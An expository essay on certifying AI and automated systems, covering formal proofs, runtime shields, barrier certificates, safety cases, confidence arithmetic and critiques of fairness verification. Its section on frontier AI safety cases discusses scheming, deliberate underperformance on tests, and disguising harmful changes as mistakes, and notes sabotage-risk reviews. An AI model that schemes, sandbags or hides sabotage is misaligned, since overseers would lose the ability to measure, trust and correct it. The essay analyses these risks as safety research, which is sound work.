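The guarantee requires the true theory to be among the candidates, which is a strong assumption about anything as complicated as a hospital or an economy. The data may also fail to distinguish the true theory from a dangerous rival. "Harm occurred" and "the sensors recorded harm" fit the same data as long as the sensors work. Bengio and colleagues show that with a small enough α, both theories are very likely to remain candidates until the sensors first fail. If tampering with the sensors counts as harm under the true theory, a system could therefore try to avoid even the first instance of tampering.

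### How errors in the world model add up

Suppose the verifier has proved that the probability of the warehouse robot colliding with something during a delivery is at most 0.001, but the world model is slightly wrong. A standard measure of such errors is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose also that in every situation the robot can reach, the model's distribution for the next step is within 0.0001 of the real one in total variation.

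To bound the real risk, start with a delivery that follows the world model for all 100 steps, then replace the model with reality one step at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of a collision by at most 0.0001. After 100 replacements the whole delivery is real, so

real probability of a collision ≤ 0.001 + 100 × 0.0001 = 0.011.

The real risk could therefore be 11 times the proved limit. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula, in which a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ if the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step. For the robot this is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.99, so the risk from errors in the model is at most about 0.01.

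A better proof would hardly help, because even proving collisions impossible in the model would only lower the bound for the real robot from 0.011 to 0.01. Over 10,000 steps, the model's errors alone could raise the bound to 1, making it useless. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a short period and then verifying it again. This keeps the bound for each period small, but the risks still add up over a year unless the world model improves.

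Somebody also has to justify the figure of 0.0001. Suppose the model only lists which positions are possible after each step. To show with 95 per cent confidence that reality departs from the list at most once in 10,000 steps, a tester must sample about 30,000 steps at random and find no exceptions. The proof about harm then depends on this statistical guarantee and on the assumption that the warehouse won't change.

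### Shields and barrier certificates

Engineers can already prove limits of this kind for systems with simple enough surroundings. A runtime shield is a program that sits between a learned system and the world and blocks actions that are too risky. Its designers use the world model to calculate, for each situation s and action a, the lowest probability of a collision that is still achievable after taking a:

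q(s, a) = sum over next situations s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′),

where v(s′) is 1 if s′ is a collision and otherwise the lowest value of q(s′, a′) for any action a′.

Suppose the robot could enter a narrow aisle. The first step is safe, but there is a 2 per cent chance that the robot will then meet an oncoming forklift it can't avoid. The shield gives this action a risk of 0.02 and can block it before the robot enters. If going around carries no risk, the shield allows that instead. The calculation doesn't involve the network that steers the robot, so the network can be any size.

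A barrier certificate proves that a system under a given controller never reaches an unsafe state. It is a function B of the system's state with three properties: B is zero or less wherever the system may start, B is positive in every unsafe state, and the controller keeps B from rising above zero.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, let v be its speed, g the gap to the obstacle and b its braking power. A suitable function is

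B = v²/(2b) − g,

which is the car's stopping distance minus the gap. Under full braking, the stopping distance and the gap shrink at the same rate, so B stays constant. A controller that brakes fully before B rises above zero therefore never hits the obstacle. At 20 metres per second, with braking power of 8 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 25 metres, so braking with a gap of 30 metres is safe.

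If the road is wet and the braking power is only 4, the stopping distance is 50 metres. The car then hits the obstacle at about 12.6 metres per second, even though the proof for the dry road was correct. A more cautious designer could assume the lowest braking power the car might have, but the car would then have to start braking much earlier on dry roads.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, explains why such methods are hard to apply more widely. Researchers now use shields during training and train neural networks to serve as certificates, but these methods require an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, require exact knowledge of how the environment changes, or become too slow in large domains. Delgrange proposes that systems keep measuring how well their world models match reality and treat unfamiliar situations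 as uncertified.

### Proving that an agent follows its principles

The same approach can check whether a system follows a stated ranking of ethical principles. Dennis and colleagues did this in 2016 for autonomous systems that choose among plans. Drechsler and Plump describe the work as showing that formal verification can prove that an agent always selects the most ethical available plan according to a given policy.

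Drechsler and Plump's own proposal, *Formal Raising*, would use such checks throughout an AI system's development. Their demonstration is a short program that compares possible actions by the principles they violate. Each principle has a priority, such as 100 for protecting life, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy. The program starts with the highest priority and counts how many principles of that priority each action violates. The action with fewer violations ranks higher, and if the actions tie, the program moves to the next priority.

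Suppose an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth endangers a life, while lying violates only truthfulness, so the program chooses the lie without anyone having written an exception for lies that save lives. If two actions tie at every level, the program reports that its principles do not rank one above the other. Some principles can also be hard rules, and an action that breaks one ranks below any action that breaks none.

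This program describes each action by six yes-or-no facts, such as whether the action involves a deliberate lie, so there are only 64 kinds of action and 4,096 ordered pairs to compare. A tester could run the program on every pair and prove that it always follows its ranking.

But the ranking can lead to bad decisions. Because it treats endangering life as a yes-or-no fact, an action that endangers a thousand people ties with one that endangers a single person. If the second action also involves a lie, the program selects the one that endangers a thousand. Drechsler and Plump suggest that later versions could account for the size and probability of harm.

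The program also relies on another component to supply the six facts. If that component fails to identify an action as life-endangering, the program may choose that action while still following its ranking. This is why Drechsler and Plump describe the guarantee as relative to the chosen specification and world model.

### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson argues that these limits rule out strong guarantees against the most serious dangers of AI. One of his examples is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that its onboard software was free of certain design errors, but they did not prove that it would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the software. He expects proofs about AI to apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies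 to these objections in detail.

The reply is that although every proof is about a model, a model can be imprecise without being wrong. A model that predicts only that a temperature will be below 50 degrees is correct whenever it is, even if nobody can predict the exact value. Engineers call such a model a sound over-approximation because it allows everything that can really happen, and perhaps more. If the robot's world model had this property, its error term would be zero, but it is difficult to show that the model leaves nothing out.

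The reply cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation as evidence that simplified models can work. The designers approximated the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most human players. However, the reply acknowledges that nobody had proved a limit on this model's error, so the example is stronger evidence that simple models are useful than that they can support guarantees.

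A monitor can provide further protection by comparing the model's predictions with what happens and switching to a simpler backup controller when they differ. The verifier then only needs to show that for the next few steps the system will stay in situations from which the backup can recover. This works for a robot that can stop, but it offers less protection when the first sign of an error is the harm itself.

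The disagreement is sharpest over biology. Dickson doubts that anyone could prove that a DNA synthesis machine will never make something dangerous, because this seems to require a detailed simulation of the human body. The reply proposes rejecting a viral sequence if any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, and the reply concedes that the wider system it envisages is beyond current capabilities. A sequence could also be dangerous without infecting anyone, for example by coding for a toxin. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares what such biological proposals require to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

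Dickson also criticises the hope of proving a failure rate of zero, but this objection does not apply to the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, which allows limits such as 1 per cent. Another objection is that AI will help with proofs long before it helps with the harder parts, world models and specifications. The reply is that AI assistants should be able to draft models and find surprising consequences of a specification, while people check the results. This could make modelling much faster, but the checkers would still have to notice what a draft left out.

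The reply also narrows the proposal to well-understood systems such as electrical grids and supply chains. It does not recommend the approach for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. The narrower proposal therefore excludes many of the systems that people most want to certify.

### Where the Safeguarded AI programme stands

ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has tried to put these ideas into practice through a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed. It originally planned to fund a general-purpose method for using advanced AI systems under proved safety limits. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the agency would build better mathematical tools for general AI systems instead of funding specialised AI systems to use the tools, because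 general systems had improved so quickly. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists the part of the programme meant to develop the general-purpose method as cancelled.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes the new goal as an open-source toolkit with which large groups of AI agents can produce formally verified products. ARIA has made cybersecurity the main application, and Dalrymple has moved from directing the programme to advising it. Cybersecurity suits proof better than most fields because much of what a world model has to describe there is other software, whose rules people can write down exactly, unlike the behaviour of workers in a warehouse.

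## The case for structured argument: safety cases

The bound on the warehouse robot's collisions needed a proof, a sampled estimate of the world model's error, and an assumption that the warehouse would not change. Assurance engineers, whose job is to show that aircraft, reactors and other dangerous systems are safe enough to use, think every certificate for a working system combines parts like these. They want a written argument that connects the parts and links each claim to its evidence, so that other people can challenge it.

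### Origins in nuclear regulation

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A company that runs a licensed nuclear site in Britain must still produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation normally expects the company to review the case at least every ten years. Other industries adopted the practice after accidents. An explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, and the public inquiry that followed brought safety cases to Britain's offshore industry.

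ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for its inspectors, divides the reasoning into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is an assertion, for example that nuclear fuel will keep its radioactive products contained during normal operation and foreseeable faults. Evidence consists of facts such as test results and operating records. An argument connects the evidence to the claim. ONR doesn't prescribe a format, but it expects a safety case to identify its own weaknesses.

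Early safety cases were mostly long prose documents, which REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation* describes as unclear and poorly structured. In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of York therefore developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which presents the argument as a diagram. Claims appear as boxes called goals, and arrows connect each goal to the smaller goals or evidence that support it. Other symbols mark the strategy for dividing a goal, the context that fixes its meaning, and any assumptions. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. The diagram only helps readers see what they would have to believe to accept the argument.

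### A safety case for the loan model

Suppose the bank bought the loan model from a supplier and cannot remove the term 0.1a. It lets the model decide alone when an applicant's debt is at most 0.4. When the debt is higher, a loan officer reviews every refusal without seeing the applicant's sex or score. The bank wants to show that fewer than 1 in 100 applicants lose a loan because of their sex. In GSN terms, its case might contain the following:

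| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Top goal | Fewer than 1 in 100 applicants lose a loan because of their sex |
| Context | "Because of their sex" means that the same application would succeed with the other value of a |
| Strategy | Argue separately about debts up to 0.4 and debts above 0.4 |
| Goal resting on a proof | For debts up to 0.4, changing a never changes the model's decision |
| Goal resting on a sample | For higher debts, changing a changes the model's decision for at most 3.5 per cent of applicants |
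| Goal resting on judgement | Officers reverse at least three-quarters of the refusals that are due to sex |

The proof is the one the verifier found earlier. For the sample, the bank randomly drew 3,000 applicants with higher debts and ran each through the model twice. The decision changed for 88 of them, which gives an upper limit of 3.5 per cent on the rate of changed decisions, with 95 per cent confidence. The figure for officers comes from a pilot in which they reversed 33 of 40 such refusals. Those officers had plenty of time for each file and knew the bank was watching, so managers had to judge whether officers would do as well on an ordinary day.

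If all three claims are true, the model wrongly refuses at most 3.5 per cent of the higher-debt applicants, and officers leave at most a quarter of those refusals in place. Less than 0.9 per cent of the higher-debt applicants are therefore still wrongly refused after review, and no applicant with a lower debt is affected. But the conclusion also requires two easily overlooked claims: that the bank runs the version of the model it tested, and that no other step in the process takes sex into account.

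Many safety cases contain steps in which the smaller claims only make the larger one likely. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want engineers to add further claims, which they call side claims, until the smaller claims guarantee the larger one, wherever that is possible. For example, an argument that a system is safe because engineers have dealt with every listed hazard needs a side claim that the list is complete. Stating that claim lets a reviewer ask for the evidence.

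### Defeaters and the weight of evidence

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of the argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds, and each could affect the bank:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false. The bank's records might show that it installed a newer version of the model last month.
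- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The testers might have drawn their 3,000 applicants only from people who applied online.
- An undercutting defeater is a flaw in the inference. If the bank concluded from its top goal that sex has no bearing on its lending, the step would fail, because debt may be a proxy for sex.

The bank can respond by showing that the doubt is mistaken, changing the system, or claiming less. Some doubts will remain. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's proposed framework, a case is good enough when no remaining credible doubt would change the conclusion and somebody has examined and consciously accepted each lesser doubt.

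Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure of this, for a claim c and evidence e, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)),

which is near 0 for worthless evidence and near 1 for strong evidence. Suppose the officers' good results in the pilot had an 80 per cent chance of occurring if officers also do well on ordinary days, and a 60 per cent chance if they don't, because people work more carefully when someone is watching. The measure is then 0.2/1.4, or about 0.14. Equally good results from a secret check of ordinary work might have had only a 10 per cent chance if the claim were false, which would raise the measure to 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

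Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer words such as "low" and "high" to numbers like these, and the question is useful without any arithmetic. For instance, a report that a system "passed N tests" is nearly worthless if it omits the failures, since almost any system will eventually pass N tests. The report has to state that the system passed N tests in a row and failed no others.

### How doubt accumulates

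The bank's argument has five necessary claims, including the two side claims. Suppose its staff are 95 per cent sure of each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all five are true is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

The claims may well not be independent, since one careless team could have both chosen a bad sample and tested the wrong version. But however the claims are related, the probability that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of the individual doubts, which is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, so the probability that all five are true is at least 75 per cent. Engineers call this the sum-of-doubts method.

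Even if a proof made the bank completely certain of the claim it supports, the figure for independent claims would rise only from 77 to 81 per cent, because the other four claims would still be in doubt.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied both calculations to part of an argument about AI-assisted cyberattacks. The claim was that if attackers used an AI system for a new kind of attack, its developer would take the system offline within seven days. This required monitors to detect the attack within one day, staff to update the safety case within five, and the shutdown to take at most one. With the side claims, the argument had seven components, and each needed about 99.3 per cent confidence for the whole argument to reach 95 per cent. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high figures, and this was only a small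 part of a full safety case.

The calculation can also be too pessimistic, because the conclusion may be true even when a supporting claim is false. If changing *a* actually alters 2.9 per cent of the model's decisions on higher-debt applicants, the bank's top goal holds even if officers reverse only two-thirds of the wrong refusals. A second argument can also increase confidence in a claim. If two arguments for the same claim each have an 80 per cent chance of being sound, and they fail independently, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one is sound.

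Critics charge that such figures give a false impression of precision. The 95 per cent is somebody's opinion, and the result of multiplying such opinions is not a measurement. A more thorough case can also score lower. If the bank had never asked whether it was running the right version, its case would have four claims and a higher score. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 proposed ways of calculating confidence in such arguments and found that all of them could give implausible results.

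Barrett and colleagues suggest having several language models estimate the probabilities independently and then revise them after seeing one another's reasoning, as panels of human experts sometimes do. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce, but the models could all make the same mistake.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes another option, which is to count defeaters and report how many the team has resolved, such as 18 out of 20. The count doesn't show how much each defeater matters, and a team could improve its score by listing trivial doubts it can easily answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns against "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording the reasons for raising or dismissing each one.

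The best defence of the numbers is that they help engineers decide what to work on. In the bank's case, the calculation shows that a better proof would achieve little and that checking the officers' ordinary work might achieve a lot. Rough estimates are enough for this, but a rule that approved every system scoring above 95 per cent would require accurate ones.

### Arguing that a use is ethically acceptable

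The bank's case deals with one kind of harm, but a structured argument can cover much more. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) offers a template for arguing that using a system is ethically acceptable overall. Under this template, a use is acceptable if the people it affects "could not reasonably reject" the decision to deploy the system in its intended setting, even if some of them still object.

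The template uses four principles from medical ethics: do good, do no unjustified harm, respect people's autonomy, and be just. A fifth principle, transparency, supports the others. For each group of people, a case lists the benefits they receive, the risks that remain for them, and the limits on their control over their own lives. The argument about justice then uses these lists to show that the overall distribution is fair, and this directly supports the case's top-level claim.

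Porter and colleagues illustrate the template with an imaginary driverless taxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places in an area five miles wide. Passengers might get cheaper and more convenient travel, residents cleaner air, and the operator a profit. A pedestrian who never uses the taxis still faces some risk of being hit by one. Whoever writes the case would have to explain why that pedestrian could not reasonably object.

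The same exercise reveals a problem with the bank's top goal. Everyone who loses a loan because of their sex has a = 1. If half of all applicants have a = 1, then "fewer than 1 in 100 applicants" allows almost 2 in 100 of that group to lose a loan this way, while nobody in the other group does. The bank might answer that quick automated decisions benefit everyone, but it would have to explain why one group should bear all the risk.

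Porter and colleagues respond to Munn's argument that principles for AI are meaningless, isolated from engineering practice and toothless. They say their template defines its terms, has a place for weighing one value against another, and can draw on detailed work such as checks of the training data. They add that regulators increasingly use ethical frameworks, which would make the principles harder to ignore.

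This addresses the charge of isolation better than the charge of meaninglessness, because "equitable" still requires interpretation. Two honest teams could fill in the template for the same taxi service and reach opposite conclusions. Porter and colleagues accept that the template depends on judgement and say that nobody should treat it as a checklist or try to automate it. With the template, though, the two teams could find the exact step at which they disagree.

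### Safety cases for frontier AI

Nobody can write a complete specification for frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, so safety cases appeal to developers and governments that need to justify decisions about them. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety policies, and that Britain's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024.

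Many of these cases rest on an inability argument, which is an argument that the model cannot cause a certain harm even if somebody wants it to. Evaluators usually identify the skills that the harm would require, test the model for them, and conclude from poor results that it lacks them. The tests are proxies for the real task, since evaluators cannot ask a model to carry out an actual catastrophe. Other cases rely on measures to control a model that could cause harm.

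Google DeepMind published an inability argument in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The danger in question was scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The argument had two parts:

- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, and the stealth of a top human expert.
- In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show enough of these abilities.

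If the first part is right, a model that lacks either ability is safe in this respect. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the argument and reported the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They praised the argument's clear structure and the decision to publish it, but found problems with both parts.

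The reviewers disputed the first part by citing accidents that caused great damage without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. If one bad change can get past ordinary controls by accident, a scheming model might only need to make a harmful change look like a mistake.

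CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight's loss was below $1 billion, the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm. Neither accident shows that a deliberate attack would succeed as easily, but together they are reason to expect DeepMind to show that stealth is necessary. The reviewers found that DeepMind supported this claim only with an intuitive comparison to human employees.

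On the second part, the reviewers concluded that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that mattered, that the model would lack them in use. The situational awareness tests covered a narrow range of tasks. The stealth tests overlapped, so poor results on several of them were weaker evidence of inability than poor results on as many independent tests would have been. A deployed model might also have tools or accumulated information that the tested model lacked, and DeepMind had not ruled out that the model underperformed on purpose.

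The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment decisions. If it was only research, some of the gaps they found, such as the missing definition of "severe harm", are less serious, but the weakness of the inference from the tests still matters.

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, make the broader criticism that frontier AI developers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers start the case during design and maintain it until the system goes out of service. Frontier developers mostly begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests revealed no serious danger. Feakins and colleagues write that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering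 decisions, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash."

They suggest that a developer worried about a model helping someone make biological weapons should begin with the training data. The safety case would record how the developer tried to limit the dangerous knowledge, what later training did to stop the model from sharing it, which safeguards cover the remaining risk, and who accepted that risk. They also object that focusing on catastrophes can leave out lesser harms, such as the psychological effects of a model that flatters its users.

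The comparison with aircraft is less helpful when nobody understands how a design decision affects behaviour. An engineer can calculate how well a thicker fan blade will withstand a bird strike. But *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* explains that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and that a supplier may change a model without notifying the companies that build on it. A frontier safety case must therefore rely on testing more than an aircraft's does. It should still cover the earlier decisions, since records of the training data and safeguards would give reviewers evidence that tests of the finished model cannot provide.

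### Who checks the argument

People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, so confirmation bias is a constant danger. They may look for evidence in favour of the system and stop when they have enough. Safety engineers call cases that only rubber-stamp a decision "paper safety". ONR's guide has an appendix on the shortcomings of the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost in an accident.

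Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking a separate team to write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. That team has an easier task, because one strong defeater is enough. The reviewers of DeepMind's case wrote three. In one they objected to the use of the tests, and in another to the reliance on human oversight, because an AI system can produce more work than people can check. In the third they argued that testing a product is never sufficient without evidence about the organisation that made it. A countercase can also be biased, but in the opposite direction, and a reader can compare the two arguments.

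Outside review is becoming more common. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, including a 2025 pilot report and a 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. But reviewers depend on what the developer discloses. Those who examined DeepMind's case had no description of the complete system and could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also acknowledged that public criticism might discourage other developers from publishing safety cases.

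Companies that build products on frontier models face a similar lack of information. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers a hypothetical company that uses an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. To argue that its robots are safe, the company would need a safety case for the agent, but frontier developers do not currently give their customers such cases.

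The same paper warns that a language model can now produce a coherent safety case that nobody in the company understands. A good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. The paper proposes that whoever approves a system should also write down what they do and do not understand about it, then take tests of whether they can explain the argument, predict the system's behavior, and revise their view when challenged. The researchers designed such tests but have not yet tried them on anyone.

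## The case that a formal property misses the ethical one

Sceptics question the assumption in the bank's safety case that its top goal, as defined, was worth establishing. They accept that a verifier can prove non-use and that a sample can bound a rate, but deny that either result shows a system is fair in the sense people wanted. Some also deny that a proof can establish anything about a working machine.

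### Proofs and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer raised this last objection in *Program verification* (1988), before most learned systems existed. He argued that deductive proof applies only to algorithms, which are abstract procedures. A program running on a computer is part of a physical process, and people can learn how physical things behave only from experience. On this view, the proof that the loan model ignores sex for debts up to 0.4 is a theorem about a formula, and it can't rule out a faulty memory chip that changes the formula's 0.1 to 0.7.

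A year later, the logician Jon Barwise replied in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* that the same reasoning would count against all applied mathematics. People prove theorems about a model of the solar system or a machine, and trust them as far as the evidence shows that the model fits. Barwise called the mistake of treating a model as the thing it represents the "Fallacy of Identification", and thought that both Fetzer and his opponents had made it. He considered computers a fairly easy case, because people understand how they work.

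Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, adds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would stop testing because they had a proof. The developers of seL4, a fully verified operating-system kernel, still test its speed, the assumptions behind its proof, and whether its interface is what they intended. But testing can't replace the proof. Paulson compares software to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

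In an online exchange, Fetzer and Martin (1990) discussed the difference between treating a proof as an absolute guarantee of a program's performance and treating it as relative, inconclusive evidence. Certifying a learned system requires only such evidence. The objection therefore adds the premise that the computer runs the formula, and engineers can gather evidence for that premise.

Barwise was more worried that a program might correctly carry out an algorithm that is wrong for the job, because its designers failed to anticipate some situation or user. Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) gives the example of a missile-warning system that reacted to radar reflections from the moon, which its designers had not predicted. A proof that the program matched its specification would not have helped.

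### From an informal demand to a formula

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) stated the underlying logical problem in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. What people require of a program is informal and the program is formal, so the step from one to the other can't itself be formal. A programmer whose verifier displays "VERIFIED" knows that the program matches its specification, but not how safe the program is or what it will do outside the limits that the specification assumed.

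De Millo and colleagues also feared that proofs would make designers careless. They called this danger the "Titanic effect", meaning that the more firmly designers believe a system can't fail, the worse its failure will be. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, had made no special provision for handling errors while a program ran, because verified programs should not have any.

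Some of their other arguments have aged badly. They predicted that no verifier would ever approve a real-life program, but seL4 is a counterexample. They also complained that real specifications are enormous and change constantly, citing the French national railway's payroll, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Non-use, by contrast, can be specified in one line that stays the same when a bank retrains its model. According to a commentary on *Letter to the Editor*, a reply published the same year, they made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions, partly because they attacked a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held.

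The logical problem remains, and a one-line specification makes it more pressing, because people who say "my sex should not matter" may mean much more than one line can express.

Checking scenarios can reduce the gap between the formal property and the ethical one. Dennis and Fisher distinguish proving that a program follows its ethical rules from establishing that the rules are right. For the second task, they and their colleagues considered an uncrewed aircraft that must make an emergency landing. Its options might include an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines or a field with people. They checked every combination of available options and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would use the road only when no empty field was available. But people still have to decide the right answer in each scenario.

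### Concepts that people dispute

A clear formula is of limited use if people disagree about the concept behind it. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness is a property of whole social and legal systems, such as courts, and that it is an error to call a software tool fair on its own.

Suppose a risk-assessment tool recommends release before trial for 60 per cent of defendants in each of two groups. A judge follows every recommendation for the first group but rejects a quarter of the release recommendations for the second. The release rates are then 60 and 45 per cent, even though the guarantee that the tool recommends release at equal rates was correct.

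This is a serious problem for a proof about the tool, because nobody has a formula for how the judge decides. It is less serious for statistical guarantees, because a tester can sample the court's final decisions instead of the tool's recommendations. The guarantee then covers the tool and the judge together.

Selbst and colleagues also argue that fairness depends on procedure and context, and that people must be free to keep disputing what it means. Firing someone because of their race is illegal, but firing them for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. This example counts against measures based only on outcomes, but less against non-use, which concerns what a decision depends on.

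The data may also not measure what people care about. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) distinguishes a concept that nobody can observe directly, such as a patient's need for care, from the quantity that stands in for it. It discusses a model that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, which predicted future costs as a substitute for future needs. Black patients had lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, and Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18 per cent of the patients the model selected were Black.

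A verifier might have proved that such a model was consistent, never penalised higher past costs and did not use race. Neither those proofs nor a larger sample that recorded only costs would have revealed that cost was a poor measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the model's predictions with separate data on patients' health. A certificate can include such a comparison as evidence, but someone must also judge what counts as need.

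Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, makes a broader argument about alignment, the goal of making AI systems act according to human values. People disagree about which values a system should follow, and even if they agreed, their behaviour would be incomplete evidence of what they want. Their values also change, partly in response to AI systems, so a system can influence the standard people later use to judge it.

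Großmann shows that even a narrow goal such as removing bias requires choices like these. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" from a computer's representation of words, but kept the one between "queen" and "female". No formula could determine which association was a stereotype and which was part of a word's meaning.

Großmann also argues that it would not be enough for each system to behave well, because harm can come from how systems and institutions interact. If police patrol one district more heavily, they record more crime there. A model trained on those records may then lead to even more patrols there, even though every record is accurate.

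One response is to base AI systems on principles that come from a fair process instead of looking for a single correct set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible but points out that people must then agree on what makes a process fair. He concludes that safety requires continuous work and that verifying a property of a model cannot establish it once and for all.

This argument rules out certifying that a system is "aligned with human values", because there is no settled specification to prove that the system meets, but it does not rule out certifying that a loan model ignores a particular input. Großmann accepts that systems can meet narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions. If values later change, the old proof will still be correct, but people may no longer want the property it establishes.

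### Proxies: using an attribute without seeing it

Non-use is one of those narrow goals, and sceptics say it misses much of what people mean by discrimination. Suppose 500 people from each of two ethnic groups apply for loans. In group A, 450 live in the north of the city and 50 in the south. In group B, the numbers are reversed. A model that receives only the applicant's postcode approves everyone in the north and refuses everyone in the south. It approves 90 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B, yet it satisfies non-use because it never receives anyone's ethnicity.

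Several proxies together can be more informative than any one of them. Suppose that postcode, school and first name each indicate the correct group 90 per cent of the time, and that within each group their errors are independent. If a model goes by the majority of the three, it identifies the correct group

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972,

or 97.2 per cent of the time. Training can produce such a combination without anyone intending it, if group membership helps to predict the outcomes in the data.

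Banning every input that carries information about ethnicity would leave few useful inputs. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines a narrower fault called proxy use. A program has proxy use of an attribute if it calculates an intermediate result that matches the attribute, so that anyone who knows one can work out the other, and if changing that result can change the program's output.

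Their examples involve a bank and four postcodes. To simplify, suppose that the postcodes have equal populations, that everyone in two of them is white and everyone in the other two is Black, and that half of each group is keen to borrow. The table compares four rules for offering loans:

| Who gets an offer | Satisfies non-use? | Equal offer rates? | Proxy use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants, identified by a race field | No | No | Yes |
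| Everyone in the two white postcodes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Everyone in one white and one Black postcode | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keen applicants in white postcodes, and reluctant ones in Black postcodes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last rule is the most troubling. Every keen white applicant gets an offer and no keen Black applicant does. Neither a proof that the rule doesn't use race nor a comparison of offer rates would detect this, because the bank never asks about race and half of each group receives an offer.

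Real proxies are imperfect, so Datta and colleagues also give a graded definition. They measure how closely an intermediate result matches the attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, using

1 − (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)) / H(X, Z).

X is the intermediate result and Z is the attribute. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. Influence is measured here by how often the decision would change if one person's intermediate result were replaced with a randomly chosen person's.

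For the model that approves only northern applicants, the influence is 0.5 but the match is about 0.36, even though a person's district indicates their group correctly 90 per cent of the time. A tester who looked only for matches above 0.5 would miss this proxy. The mathematics does not determine the threshold, so somebody has to choose it.

Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of what it means for a model to use an attribute can meet all four of the following reasonable conditions if it is based only on the model's inputs and outputs. Direct use of the attribute must count as use. Replacing the attribute with a perfect predictor of it must not change the verdict. Adding an input that the model ignores must not change the verdict. A model whose inputs carry no information about the attribute must not count as using it.

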